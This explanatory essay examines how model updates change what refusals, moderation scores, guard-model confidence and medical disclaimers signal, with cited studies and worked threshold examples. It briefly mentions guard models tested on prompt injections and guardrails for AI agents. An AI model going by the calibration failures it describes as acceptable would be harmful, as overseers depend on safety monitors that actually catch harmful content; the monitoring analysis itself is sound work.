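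The share of refusals that concern harmful requests can rise even when a model refuses fewer of those requests, so it is the wrong figure for detecting this problem. Suppose fine-tuning lowers the refusal rate of the old model in the first example from 90% to 60% on harmful requests and from 2% to 0.5% on harmless ones. The model now refuses 60 harmful requests and about 50 harmless ones, so the share rises from 31% to 55%, and each refusal is better evidence that a request is harmful. But the number of harmful requests that the model does not refuse has risen from 10 to 40. To notice that increase, the customer has to test the fine-tuned model on requests that it ought to refuse.

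## Moderation scores, risk flags and written warnings

Anthropic chooses the threshold at which its classifiers refuse a request. A moderation service instead gives customers the scores, so the operators of a children's game and a crime-fiction site can set different thresholds for violence. But the provider still controls the scale, and a threshold that worked for one model may be far too strict or too lax for its replacement.

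### From text to scores to a flag

OpenAI's free moderation service checks text and images for 13 categories of harm, such as harassment, self-harm and graphic violence. For each category, it returns a score from 0 to 1 and a yes-or-no verdict. The `flagged` field gives an overall verdict. Customers can use these verdicts or apply their own thresholds to the scores, for example by sending every message with a violence score of 0.7 or more to a reviewer. OpenAI describes the scores as signals for the customer's own policy and advises against using them to block content automatically.

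Seven of the categories cover only text, and an image sent without text always gets a score of 0 in them. A harassment score of 0 for a photo of an abusive note therefore means the service did not check the photo for harassment.

A moderation model can flag a chatbot's reply that isn't harmful, such as a refusal that discusses harmful content. If an update makes the chatbot explain its refusals at greater length, the number of flagged replies could rise even though the moderation model hasn't changed.

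### A new scale under an old threshold

In September 2024, OpenAI replaced its moderation model with one built on GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) said the new scores better reflected the probability that content violates a policy and would be much more consistent across future models. So a score of 0.3 meant something different after the change.

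OpenAI is more cautious in its current guide, which says that the company plans to keep upgrading the model and that custom policies based on the scores "may need recalibration over time". The promise of consistency had not really been tested by June 2026, when OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) still presented the 2024 version as the service's model. That document reports how well the model ranks texts in each category but gives no calibration figures.

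In *Omni-moderation-latest is way too sensitive*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, the developer adharbertwork reported that the new model flagged about 1,000 items a day in tests, compared with about 10 for the old model. The developer's company checked a few thousand items a day with custom thresholds, and raising the thresholds had not solved the problem. Another forum member replied that the new model used a different scale and that customers had to reset their thresholds. adharbertwork's report is one user's account, with no data that others could check.

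A change of scale could produce such a jump without any change in how the model ranks messages. Suppose that a customer has 2,500 messages a day and flags those that score above 0.50. The old model scores 10 messages above 0.50 and 1,000 above 0.01. The odds that correspond to a score s are s / (1 − s), and the new model multiplies them by 99:

new odds = 99 × old odds

| Old score | New score |
|---|---|
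| 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 0.04 | 0.80 |
| 0.08 | 0.90 |
| 0.50 | 0.99 |

With the threshold still at 0.50, the customer now gets 1,000 flags. A threshold of 0.90 still flags every message that the old model scored above about 0.08. Only a threshold of 0.99 reduces the flags to the original 10 messages. A developer who raised the threshold in small steps could easily conclude that thresholds had stopped working. They could reach the same conclusion if their software read OpenAI's `flagged` field, which a customer's own thresholds don't affect. The new model also added two categories, for advice on violent and non-violent wrongdoing, so the overall flag covers more kinds of content.

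The account doesn't show whether accuracy rose or fell. The developer called the new flags false but did not report how many anyone had reviewed. The old thresholds may have let hundreds of harmful messages through each day, or nearly all the new flags may have been mistakes. To find out, someone would have to label a sample of messages that only the new model flagged and a sample that neither model flagged.

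OpenAI's claim of calibration does not establish that the new scores are accurate for this developer's messages. If they were, more than half of the messages scoring above 0.50 would violate a policy. But the accuracy of a score, like the meaning of a refusal, depends on how common harm is in the traffic. For example, *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that scores from Google's Perspective API, a widely used service that rates text for toxicity, are based on an assumed even split between toxic and non-toxic text. Suppose that a score of 0.90 is accurate for such a mix, which means odds of 9 to 1. If only 1% of a forum's comments are toxic, and the comments otherwise resemble those in the mix, the odds fall to 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%.

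### The same texts, scored twice

Perspective also provides better evidence than the forum post of how an unannounced update can change scores, because researchers scored the same texts before and after it. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) reports new scores from February 2023 for about 100,000 text fragments that other researchers had scored by September 2020. At the same threshold of 0.5, the number of fragments classed as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676.

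About 10,000 fragments went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way. Most of this looks like a shift toward lower scores, but the update must also have changed how some fragments rank against each other, since lowering every score would not push any fragment above the threshold.

The change also affected published comparisons of language models. HELM, a public benchmark, had used Perspective to measure how often 37 models produced toxic text, but had scored them at different times. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the outputs together, OpenAI's text-curie-001 went from 35th least toxic to 23rd, although its text had not changed.

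Google did not let users request a fixed version of Perspective, and it plans to close the service at the end of 2026. After that, nobody will be able to rescore old texts with Perspective to check a published result.

### How well calibrated safety classifiers are

Many companies instead run a guard model, a language model trained to label prompts or replies as safe or unsafe. Its score is usually the token probability of the word "unsafe". Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models on 12 datasets and found them generally overconfident. The nine included three versions of Meta's Llama Guard, which had the following expected calibration errors (ECE).

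| Test data | Llama Guard | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation prompts | 0.090 | 0.137 | 0.139 |
| HarmBench's harmful prompts | 0.681 | 0.303 | 0.088 |
| Average of seven prompt sets | 0.285 | 0.229 | 0.161 |
| Average of four reply sets | 0.227 | 0.232 | 0.240 |

On average, each new version was better calibrated on prompts, but none was better on replies. For a customer whose traffic resembled OpenAI's test prompts, the first upgrade would have worsened calibration and the second would not have improved it.

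Newer classifiers have the same problem. Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, tested Alibaba's Qwen3Guard on two sets of moderation prompts and one set of prompt injections, which are hidden instructions meant to hijack a model. Its ECEs were 0.085, 0.277 and 0.474, respectively. Yet it separated safe from unsafe inputs best on the prompt injections, with an AUROC of 0.968, so its scores there ranked inputs very well but were nearly useless as probabilities. OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna, which has an interface for returning probabilities, had ECEs of 0.103, 0.297 and 0.262 on the same sets.

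Errors of this size make thresholds unreliable when customers set them by reading scores as probabilities. If scores are calibrated, allowing only messages that score below 0.05 keeps the harmful share of allowed messages below 5%. Messoudi and Mansar found that simple ways of choosing a threshold, including this one, exceeded the intended risk in roughly half of their tests. Their safety and moderation sets were 44% to 67% harmful, so in ordinary traffic, harmful messages might make up a smaller share of what the same thresholds allow.

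Dedicated guards still tend to be better calibrated than general chat models. In *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), four guards had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.13, compared with 0.205 for six general models on the same items. Temperature scaling cut the general models' error to between a third and a sixth of what it had been, but it didn't change any decision about whether to flag an item. OLMo-2-7B had nearly the lowest calibration error of the six general models but missed 54% of harmful items.

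### Whether a threshold carries over

A threshold can fail even when a new model ranks items as well as the old one. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) tested two sizes of Google's ShieldGemma on the same set of chatbot replies. The smaller model ranked unsafe replies slightly better, with an average precision of 0.91 against 0.88. But at a threshold of 0.5, its F1 score, which falls with both missed harm and false alarms, was 0.26, compared with 0.63 for the larger model. A customer who switched from the larger model to the smaller one and kept the threshold would have got much worse decisions.

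Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this problem across 16 updates of open models. They used probes, small classifiers that use a language model's internal activity to estimate whether a prompt is harmful. They set each probe's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the language model without changing the probe or threshold. Four of the updates were new releases of chat models, the kind of update a customer would most often face.

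| Update | False alarms, new rate ÷ old rate | Harmful prompts caught, old → new | AUROC, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |
| Llama-3 to Llama-3.1 (8B) | 2.25 | 77.3% → 83.9% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 (7B) | 1.03 | 74.3% → 69.7% | 0.979 → 0.975 |
| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini | 1.17 | 73.2% → 74.1% | 0.978 → 0.977 |

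After the Mistral update, the probe caught only half as many harmful prompts, although its ability to rank harmful prompts above harmless ones, which AUROC measures, had barely changed. A team that monitored only AUROC would have missed the drop. The Llama update more than doubled false alarms, while the other two updates did little damage. The Llama and Qwen releases also changed the default text around each prompt, which may account for part of their effect.

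The largest jump in false alarms, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came from replacing a Mistral base model with its chat version, while AUROC fell by less than 0.006. Shire and Kim could explain most such changes by how far the scores of harmless prompts had moved and how much they had spread out. Resetting the threshold using stored harmless prompts brought the false-alarm rate back to its target in all nine cases where they tried it.

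New traffic can also make a threshold unreliable. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) describes a guardrail for AI agents whose threshold gave no alerts on 192 legitimate replies from either of two models. On new legitimate tasks with different wording and source formats, the same threshold flagged 15 of 192 replies from one model and 69 of 192 from the other.

### When the category list changes

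When an update changes what a classifier detects, adjusting the threshold cannot restore the score's old meaning. Llama Guard had six categories of harm in its first version and 13 in its third, according to *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026). Shire and Kim left Llama Guard out of their main comparison because of this change.

Changing the list of harms that a classifier covers matters most for the messages it does not flag. Google's ShieldGemma covers only four types of harm, and it missed 50.2% of the harmful items in Hu's tests, many of which lay outside those types. "Not flagged" by ShieldGemma means only that a message probably does not contain any of those four types of harm. A customer who switched to ShieldGemma from a classifier that covers more types would have to treat unflagged messages with more suspicion, even if both classifiers were perfectly calibrated on their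 own categories.

OpenAI's 2024 update added to its list of moderation categories. Instructions for shoplifting, which had no category of their own before, now fall under `illicit`. Customers whose rules read only the older categories don't benefit from the addition. Those who rely on `flagged` may see more flags even if their users' behavior hasn't changed.

### Medical disclaimers since 2022

Written warnings have no score or category, so a change in how often they appear is harder to notice. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) measured how often models from five companies state that they are not medical professionals. The study used 500 questions that patients commonly search for online and 1,500 medical images (mammograms, chest X-rays and photos of skin conditions). Between February and April 2025, each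 item was submitted three times to every model that could handle it. The answers were then searched for disclaimer phrases and reviewed by hand.

On the medical questions, the share of answers with a disclaimer fell with each year of release.

| Models released in | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, in the version that OpenAI still offered in 2025, so the trend depends on which models represent each year. Comparisons within one product are more informative. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash gave disclaimers in 57.2% of answers to questions, and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 2.1%. On mammograms, GPT-4o's rate fell from 11.7% in the May 2024 version to 1.7% in August and zero in November. A customer who requested "GPT-4o" without specifying a version could therefore have lost the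 warning within six months.

Sharma and colleagues report that the disclaimer rate for images fell from 19.6% for 2023 models to 1.05% for 2025 models. The second figure doesn't fit their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash still gave disclaimers for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin photos, and a simple average over the four 2025 models would be about 10%. On chest X-rays, Gemini's rate had risen from 54.1% for version 1.5 Flash. Disclaimers on images did decline for OpenAI's models, but the decline was less general than the 1.05% figure suggests.

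The researchers also did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer. A model that replaced "I am not a doctor" with "show this to your doctor today" would therefore appear to have stopped warning users, although the new sentence may be more useful. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, so its figures do not describe today's models.

### Two readings of a missing warning

A user who gets an answer without a warning might conclude that the answer is safe, or that the model no longer gives warnings. Sharma and colleagues found some support for the first conclusion. Models that diagnosed the images more accurately gave fewer disclaimers (correlation −0.64). But this correlation is across models, and newer models may be more accurate and give fewer warnings for unrelated reasons. It does not show that any one model's answers are more accurate when they come without a warning.

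Warnings did carry some information in older models. GPT-4 Turbo gave disclaimers for 34% of all mammograms and for 52% of those in the most suspicious of five equally sized categories. A disclaimer therefore raised the chance that a mammogram was in the top category from 20% to 31%, and the absence of one lowered it to 15%. GPT-4.5 never gave a disclaimer, so the absence of one left the chance at 20%.

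Other disclaimers depended mainly on the topic. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but in only 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions, where a mistake can also be dangerous. A missing warning about a drug combination was never good evidence that the combination was safe.

Updating to a more accurate model can make answers without a warning less reliable. Suppose the old model gets 10 of 100 answers wrong and attaches a warning to 8 of the wrong answers and 18 of the right ones. Of the 74 answers without a warning, 2 are wrong, or 2.7%. The new model gets only 6 of 100 wrong but never warns, so 6% of its answers without a warning are wrong. A patient who had learned to double-check only the answers with warnings would act on three times as many wrong answers.

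## What happens to people and automated rules tuned to the old model

The patient who double-checks only the answers with warnings follows a rule that suited the old model. Companies write similar rules into their software, usually to save money. The software accepts an answer unchecked when a review would cost more than the errors it would prevent.

### Where a 90% threshold comes from

Suppose that an answer has probability p of being right, that a review costs r, and that an error nobody catches costs L. Accepting the answer unchecked costs (1 − p) × L on average. Sending it to a reviewer who catches every error costs r. Accepting is cheaper when

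(1 − p) × L < r, or p > 1 − r / L.

If a review costs $4 and an error costs $40, a review is worthwhile when the model's confidence is below 1 − 4/40, or 90%. If reviewers catch only a share c of the errors, a review is worth less and the threshold falls to 1 − r / (c × L), where r is the cost of a review and L is the cost of an error. For reviewers who catch 80% of errors, the threshold is 87.5%.

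The formula needs the true probability p, but the software has only the model's confidence, which matches p only while the model is calibrated. The following illustrative figures compare two models on 10,000 cases, assuming a 90% threshold and reviewers who catch every error.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all cases | 85% | 88% |
| Answers accepted unchecked | 6,000 | 8,500 |
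| Share of those that are right | 95% | 91% |
| Unreviewed errors | 300 | 765 |
| Cost of unreviewed errors | $12,000 | $30,600 |
| Cost of reviews | $16,000 | $6,000 |
| Total cost | $28,000 | $36,600 |

The new model makes 300 fewer errors than the old one, but more than twice as many get past the rule. The company may well think the update is a success at first, because the review bill drops by $10,000 immediately, while complaints may not reveal the errors until months later.

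Checking the accepted answers could also mislead the company, because they are right 91% of the time, which is still above 90%. But suppose the 6,000 answers with the highest scores are right 96% of the time and the other 2,500 only 79% of the time. Reviewing those 2,500 would cost $10,000 and prevent 525 errors worth $21,000. The total cost would fall to $25,600, less than under the old model. The extra cost therefore comes from keeping the old threshold, not from the new model itself.

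### A more accurate model that makes the team worse

People form rules like this without writing them down. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied what happens when an update breaks them. The workshop version, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, gives the example of a doctor who uses a system that predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to the hospital. After a year, she has learned to trust it on elderly patients. Its replacement is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on those patients.

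The researchers tested this with a game in which online workers labeled objects as defective or not defective. An AI called Marvin recommended a label and was right 80% of the time. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents. Workers could also have the correct label computed, which earned nothing. Accepting makes money on average only when Marvin is right more than 80% of the time, so workers who always accepted would break even.

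The correct labels were random, so workers could not learn the task itself. To earn anything, they had to learn where Marvin failed, for example on every blue square. A worker who knew exactly when Marvin failed would accept its answers on the other 80 of every 100 objects and earn $3.20.

After 75 of the 150 objects, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. The update only removed errors for some workers, but for others it also introduced errors on objects that Marvin used to get right. Workers who faced new errors did worse than those whose Marvin never changed, while the update without new errors improved results. In the worst case, all 15 of the new Marvin's errors per 100 objects would be among the 80 that a worker had learned to accept, and earnings would drop from $3.20 to 20 cents. Performance stabilized again once workers learned the new pattern.

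Ordinary retraining can produce large incompatibilities. When the researchers increased the training data for a simple model of in-hospital deaths from 200 examples to 5,000, its AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.77. But the new model kept only 40% of the old model's correct predictions and got the rest wrong (negative flips).

### How quickly people learn a new meaning

*Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested how well people learn what an AI's confidence scores mean. The 200 participants saw the confidence scores of a simulated AI that was right half the time. They judged whether each of 50 answers was right and learned the truth immediately afterwards. One of the four groups saw reversed scores, so low confidence meant the answer was probably right.

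| Confidence scores | Correct judgments, first 10 answers | Correct judgments, last 10 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People can therefore learn to correct for overconfidence within minutes. Reversed scores were much harder to correct for. In the last 20 answers, 44% of the group that saw them were still at or below 60% accuracy, compared with less than 15% in the other groups.

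Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a formula for v, the probability that a person gives to an answer being right when the AI states confidence c:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is the weight they put on its confidence. After each answer, both values move in proportion to the surprise, so a mistake in an answer the person trusted has a large effect. To adapt to a uniform shift in the scores, the person has to change b. Adapting to reversed scores requires a negative w, and the people who failed to do so ended with an average w of about zero, meaning they ignored the AI's confidence.

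By the end, b averaged −1.9 in the overconfident group and 2.5 in the underconfident group, while w was between 2.7 and 2.9 in both. With these values, a person in the first group would expect an answer with 60% confidence to be right about a third of the time, and a person in the second group would expect it to be right 97% of the time. Someone who moved from the underconfident AI to the overconfident one would at first greatly overestimate how often its answers were right.

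Each person in the experiment saw one pattern throughout, so the experiment did not test a change from one pattern to another. It also made learning easy. The scores were so informative that a perfect judge could have been right 97% of the time, and participants learned immediately whether each answer was correct, which few people do at work.

In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) changed how reliable a system's confidence was partway through the experiment. Participants saw the confidence of a simulated question-answering system, then bet up to 10 cents on whether its answer was right. One group saw 10 questions with reliable confidence, then 5 confidently wrong answers, then 45 more questions with reliable confidence. Their average bet was 5 cents, compared with 7 cents for people who never saw the confidently wrong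 answers, and they judged 78% of answers correctly instead of 89%. Another group, which saw five right answers with low confidence instead, lost less trust but later earned almost as little as the first group.

The researchers then varied the number of confidently wrong answers.

| Confidently wrong answers | Later earnings per question | Correct judgments, up to question 40 | Correct judgments, after question 40 |
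|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3 cents | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 4.8 cents | 87% | 88% |
| 3 | 5.0 cents | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | 4.0 cents | 86% | 90% |
| 7 | 3.7 cents | 80% | 86% |
| 9 | 2.9 cents | 72% | 84% |

After five or more bad answers, people's judgment partly recovered, but their bets hardly did. They lost money because they distrusted a signal that was reliable again. A company that withdraws a bad update should expect some users to behave the same way for a while.

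The strongest evidence of quick adaptation comes from image generators. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, asked 1,893 people to recreate a picture in at least ten tries, using either OpenAI's DALL-E 2 or its successor, DALL-E 3. People using DALL-E 3 came closer to the original picture. When the researchers ran the prompts written for DALL-E 2 through DALL-E 3, they got only 51% of that gain, and the other 49% came from people adapting their prompts to the better model.

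These people could see after every try how far they were from the target, whereas a clerk who reads "90%" on a claim letter has no way to see whether the number is right. Hidden changes also interfered with the users' own efforts. When GPT-4 rewrote a third group's prompts without their knowledge, 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage disappeared.

### Whether users notice an update

People can deliberately relearn a signal only if they know it has changed. *What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2023) tested whether 252 people could notice a change of face-recognition model while they searched for matches to Civil War portraits. The newer model ranked correct matches much higher and returned about 20 candidates per search instead of 378. Each person did eight searches, with the model chosen at random each time, and said whether the model differed from the one used in the previous search.

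They were right in 48.9% of 1,764 comparisons, about as often as if they had guessed. They reported a change in 57% of cases when the model had changed and in 62% when it had not. The comparison was hard because each search usually involved a different portrait, so a clerk who handles similar forms every day might do better.

The newer model found 76% of the true matches in the researchers' own tests, up from 54%. But the share that participants identified rose only from 56% to 63%, and their false alarms did not fall. Even so, the odds that they would declare two faces a match were 46% higher with the newer model.

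Telling people about an update does not ensure that they understand it. In a second study, ten regular users of a photo identification site could switch between the same two models, but nobody told them how the models differed. They preferred the new model for 54 photos, the old one for 27 and both together for 19. Some thought the new model matched facial features better, while another thought the old one used more features. Some also thought the old model was slower, although both took the same time.

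Telling users that a model has changed may help. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites experiments in which users often kept trusting a system after an update made it worse, and in which simply announcing the change helped repair trust after failures.

None of the experiments described here replaced a language model while people were using it and then followed the same people. The experiments show how an update can lead users to make mistakes, but not how much a typical chatbot update harms them.

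### What readers take from words such as "possible"

Many users see a model's confidence only in words, and readers disagree about what those words mean. According to research cited in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. They also take such words to mean a higher probability when an event is common or its consequences are severe. Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025), in *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, note that patients' interpretations of words such as "rare" and "common" vary widely and differ from the European Commission's definitions.

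Readers disagree about what probability "possible" means, which makes an update harder to notice. If the old model used "possible" for a 50% chance and the new one uses it for a 30% chance, both uses are within the range readers accept, so no single answer looks wrong.

Readers' trust in an answer also depends on its length, not only on how it words its confidence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people estimate how likely answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o were to be right. Participants who saw the models' explanations but no confidence scores tended to overestimate accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. An update that only makes replies longer could therefore raise users' trust without making the answers more accurate.

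The gap narrowed when the researchers matched the opening words of each explanation to the model's token probabilities. This fix would also depend on the model version, because an update that changes the token probabilities would change when the hedging appears.

Changing how an application displays uncertainty can also change how much people check the model's answers, even if the model stays the same. In the experiment reported in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty on individual tokens made people agree with the AI more, with no sign that they became better at finding its errors. Marking uncertain relations within an answer made them click fewer links and do fewer web searches.

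Research on this subject is limited. The systematic review *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* found only three studies of how AI systems communicate confidence. These studies averaged 151 participants, and all three used simulated systems. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites evidence that people's reactions are highly sensitive to how a model phrases its uncertainty, so results for one phrase may not apply to another.

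### Prompts and programs built on one version

Software does not adapt to a new model unless someone changes it. *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2023) is an early study of the consequences, now dated because its models are from 2022 and 2023. It used five OpenAI models to label comments as toxic or non-toxic, with four prompts and two sets of comments. It compared the models in pairs, treating each newer model as a replacement for an older one. Accuracy fell in 58.8% of the combinations of update, prompt and comment set.

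The best prompt also changed. For the first four models, a detailed instruction had worked best on general internet comments. With the fifth, it was 8.7 points less accurate than a short instruction with two examples.

One update, from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003, lowered accuracy by an average of 16.8 points on discussions from the programming site GitHub and raised it by 11.8 points on the general comments. Ma and colleagues suspect that the new model's different training method caused these changes. The results could also be described more simply, as the new model calling fewer texts toxic. That would raise accuracy on the general comments, only 4.1% of which were toxic, and lower it on the GitHub discussions, 42.5% of which were toxic. A program that called every general comment non-toxic would have been 95.9% accurate, better than any combination of model and prompt in the study.

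Across all the updates, 10.9% of individual predictions went from right to wrong. In 63.8% of these newly wrong cases, the model gave the same label in all 20 runs of the text, so a customer could not have caught the errors by checking whether the label changed between runs.

Xu and Wu (2026) show in *What Aggregate Scores Miss* that such reversals persist in much stronger models. They ran 900 test items 50 times each on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They counted an item as reliably better or worse if its success rate changed by at least 20 points and the change was unlikely to be due to chance.

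| Update and test | Change in average score | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5, knowledge | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5, math | +7.3 points | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5, following instructions | +1.9 points | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol, knowledge | +1.4 points | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol, math | −4.1 points | 9.0% | 15.0% |
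| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol, following instructions | −3.9 points | 6.7% | 13.3% |

When the researchers shuffled the version labels as a check, their method found no reliable changes, so noise does not explain these results. But they chose tests on which the models' success varied, and easier work would probably show fewer changes.

The last row matters most for software. The drop shrank from 3.9 points to 0.04 under looser scoring, which forgives small differences in format. A program that requires an exact format would fail more often, even though a person reading the replies might see no decline.

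Going back to the old version can also introduce errors. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models that judge whether search results are relevant. With one prompt, moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the old model's correct judgments, but moving back lost 21.8% of the newer model's. A customer who has adapted to the new version may lose more by reverting than by staying.

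### How one shifted score passes through a company

Many companies use one score for several decisions. Suppose a marketplace uses a model to score messages for risk. Messages at 0.7 or above go to a reviewer, and those at 0.9 or above also go to a specialist. A new model ranks the messages in the same order but gives lower scores, so only those that used to reach 0.9 now reach 0.7 and go to a reviewer.

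| Each week | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent to a reviewer | 500 | 100 |
| Harmful messages among them | 240 | 80 |
| Messages also sent to a specialist | 100 | 10 |
| Share of reviewed messages found harmful | 48% | 80% |
| Harmful messages nobody reviews | 60 | 220 |

First, the routing rule stops sending 400 messages a week to a reviewer. Fewer cases are also escalated, so the specialist may conclude that serious ones have become rare. The change looks like an improvement in the company's statistics, because reviewers waste less time on harmless messages and the number of confirmed harmful messages falls by two thirds. A manager might reasonably cut the review team, even though the number of unreviewed harmful messages has more than tripled.

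The error also affects later decisions. If the company trains its next filter on reviewed messages, the training data will include few moderately risky ones. A rule that suspends accounts after repeated flags, like the earlier rule for repeated refusals, will suspend fewer of the accounts it should.

A rise in scores is easier to notice because it creates work, as it did for the developer whose daily flags multiplied after OpenAI's moderation update. When scores fall, the only people who notice may be those who receive the harmful messages.

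If one model in a chain writes "unlikely" instead of a number and a second model converts the word into a risk score, an update to either model can change the score. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites a finding that language models turn such phrases into numbers much as people do, but that the models' prior beliefs about the statement distort the numbers.

Sometimes a program hides a model's failure completely. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) examined how open-source applications handled the shutdown of models they relied on from providers. One application, which identified dog breeds, kept running after its model was shut down and answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

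### Should users have relied on undocumented behavior?

Developers could fairly object that they never promised to keep the meaning of confidence scores or refusals stable. They document the fields in a response but not how often an answer with 90% confidence is right. Some also warn customers, as OpenAI does when it says that custom moderation policies may need recalibration. On this view, customers who build on a pattern they have only observed do so at their own risk.

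Preserving every such pattern would also hold back improvements. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, reviewed 143 changelogs from five developers. It reports that updated models were on average 10.2% more accurate on graduate-level questions than at their first release, and 32.3% more accurate on math.

Customers' habits also support the objection. Kim estimates that 82% of moves away from a retired model came after the shutdown date. About 93% of the code changes simply replaced the model's name. Only 4.5% of the accompanying messages mentioned an evaluation or regression test, and 11% of the changes added a line of code to check results. Some teams may have tested without recording it, but many probably kept thresholds and prompts chosen for another model.

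Users cannot avoid learning undocumented behavior. A confidence score is useless to someone who doesn't know how often answers with that score are right, and launch documents rarely include this information. Customers have to learn what the score means from experience or ignore it. Often they learn without trying. Nobody told Li and Steyvers's participants how accurate the AI was, but most had worked out what its confidence meant within 50 answers.

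Software engineers call this Hyrum's law, after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright. It holds that once a system has enough users, someone will depend on each of its observable behaviors, whatever its documentation promises. Ma and colleagues accordingly define a language model's API to include its behavior as well as its technical format.

Customers also cannot keep using a tested model indefinitely, because a hosted model stops working when its provider retires it. According to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), providers publish release notes but rarely disclose what an update made worse, so developers have to work out the effects themselves afterwards.

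The objection is convincing when a developer has announced a change and the customer has had time to test it, but much weaker when the model changes and its name does not. For example, when the ratings on Grok's website jumped in November 2025, users had no official notice that would have prompted them to test it again.

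## How users of a model can detect a shift and reset thresholds

A customer who knows an update is coming can find out how it changes a signal by running the old and new versions on the same items before switching. The model calls are usually cheap, and most of the cost is in having people label the items.

### Comparing two versions before a switch

The customer first builds a fixed test set from its own recent traffic and has people record the right answer to each item. The set also needs requests the model should refuse, and similar ones it should answer, in every category that matters to the customer. The provider will eventually retire the old version, so the customer should store that version's full response to each item, including confidence scores, refusal fields and the name of the model that answered.

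The next step is to run each version twice to measure its noise. Suppose an insurance office has 1,000 labeled letters and accepts answers at 90% confidence or above. Between two runs of the old version, 40 letters cross that threshold in either direction, and between two runs of the new version, 50 do. If 140 cross it between the old and new versions, that is about 95 more than noise alone would produce. Every run should use the same prompt and settings, because rewording the prompt can change scores even when the model stays the same.

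The office then compares the two versions' accuracy within each band of confidence, such as 90% and above, because overall accuracy can rise while accuracy in the top band falls. To compare refusals, it counts the harmful requests that each version answered and the harmless ones that each refused, in each category. It should count partial answers separately, and distinguish a safety classifier's refusals from those the model writes.

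The results determine the repair. Zhang and Yang's audit of replaced grading models follows a similar order.

| Result on the test set | Repair |
|---|---|
| No difference beyond noise | Keep the threshold |
| Accuracy within bands changed, but the ranking held | Recalibrate the scores and reset the threshold |
| The versions rank items differently by more than noise | Rescore stored items and set a new threshold from labeled outcomes, or keep the old version |
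| Most items get the same score | Stop using the score until another prompt or signal separates the items |
| Refusals changed in some categories | Rewrite the rules that depend on those categories |

### How many labeled cases the comparison needs

If a share p of the answers in a band is right, estimating that share to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, takes about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

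labeled cases. For an accuracy near 90% and a margin of 3 points, this gives 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0009, or about 384. A margin of 5 points takes only 138 cases, while a margin of 1 point takes about 3,460.

All 384 cases must come from the band being checked. If 60% of the office's answers have a confidence of 90% or more, the office needs 640 random letters to get 384 in that band. A band that holds 5% of the answers would take 7,680 random letters, so picking letters directly from that band takes less work.

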